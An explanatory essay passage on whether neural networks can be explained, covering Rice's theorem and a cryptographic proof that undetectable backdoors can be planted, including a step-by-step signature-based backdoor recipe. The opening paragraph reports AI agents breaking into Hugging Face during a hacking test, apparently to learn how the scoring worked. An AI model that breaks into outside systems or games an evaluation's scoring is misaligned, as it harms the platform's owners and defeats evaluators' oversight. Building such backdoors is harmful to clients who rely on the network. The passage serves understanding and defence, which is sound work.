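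Reasoning text can still be valuable evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' records and concluded in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR had to infer this motive from what the agents wrote and did in this one incident.

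### What two proofs rule out

Two mathematical results might seem to rule out finding a listing. The first is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program, from its text, whether it has the property.

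To illustrate the proof with the thermostat, suppose a procedure could decide, for any program, whether it works as a thermostat that heats below 18 degrees. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then acts as such a thermostat. The new program works as a thermostat only if P eventually stops. The procedure would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

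The theorem also applies to programs written by people, and people read those every day. It rules out a single method that would work for all programs, but it does not rule out explaining a particular one, such as the transformer that adds angles.

The theorem also does not apply to a single pass through an ordinary network, which always ends after a fixed number of steps. *microgpt* never uses more than 16 characters, each with 27 possible values, so it has fewer than 10²³ possible inputs. In principle, a complete table of its predictions could be used to answer every question about them. Making the table would take about 2.6 million years at a billion inputs per second, which is impractical but not logically impossible. A language model that can go on writing indefinitely and use a computer is closer to the programs the theorem covers, but the theorem would still not prevent anyone from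 explaining that one model.

The second result comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a network for a client can hide a backdoor that makes the network misbehave on inputs containing a secret signal. The simpler version uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

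1. The attacker starts with a normal network, for example one that approves or rejects loans.
2. The attacker adds a part that checks whether some small details of the application form a valid signature for the rest.
3. If they do, the network approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives the normal answer.

A client who only tests the network would have to forge a signature to notice the difference, and cryptographers believe no efficient method can do this. A client who inspects the weights could still find the part that checks signatures. The second version prevents this for certain training methods that use random features, in which some weights are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker replaces these with numbers that contain a hidden pattern but that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Even a client with all the weights and the training data cannot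 then detect the backdoor, if the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think.

This does not make ordinary networks unreadable. The attacker builds the backdoor deliberately and keeps a key, whereas ordinary training does not reward a network for containing such a backdoor. The proof also covers only the network's response to the secret signal, so it does not limit how well people can explain the rest of the network's behaviour. Some planted behaviours lack this protection. Marks and colleagues planted theirs by training on documents and examples, and three teams found it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as its title indicates, makes a similar distinction between backdoors that come from manipulated training data and those that rely on cryptography.

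The result matters to anyone who receives a network from a party they don't trust, because no efficient inspection can guarantee that the network has no backdoor. In a 2025 paper, Goldwasser and three colleagues turned to a different defence, removing backdoors without detecting them first.
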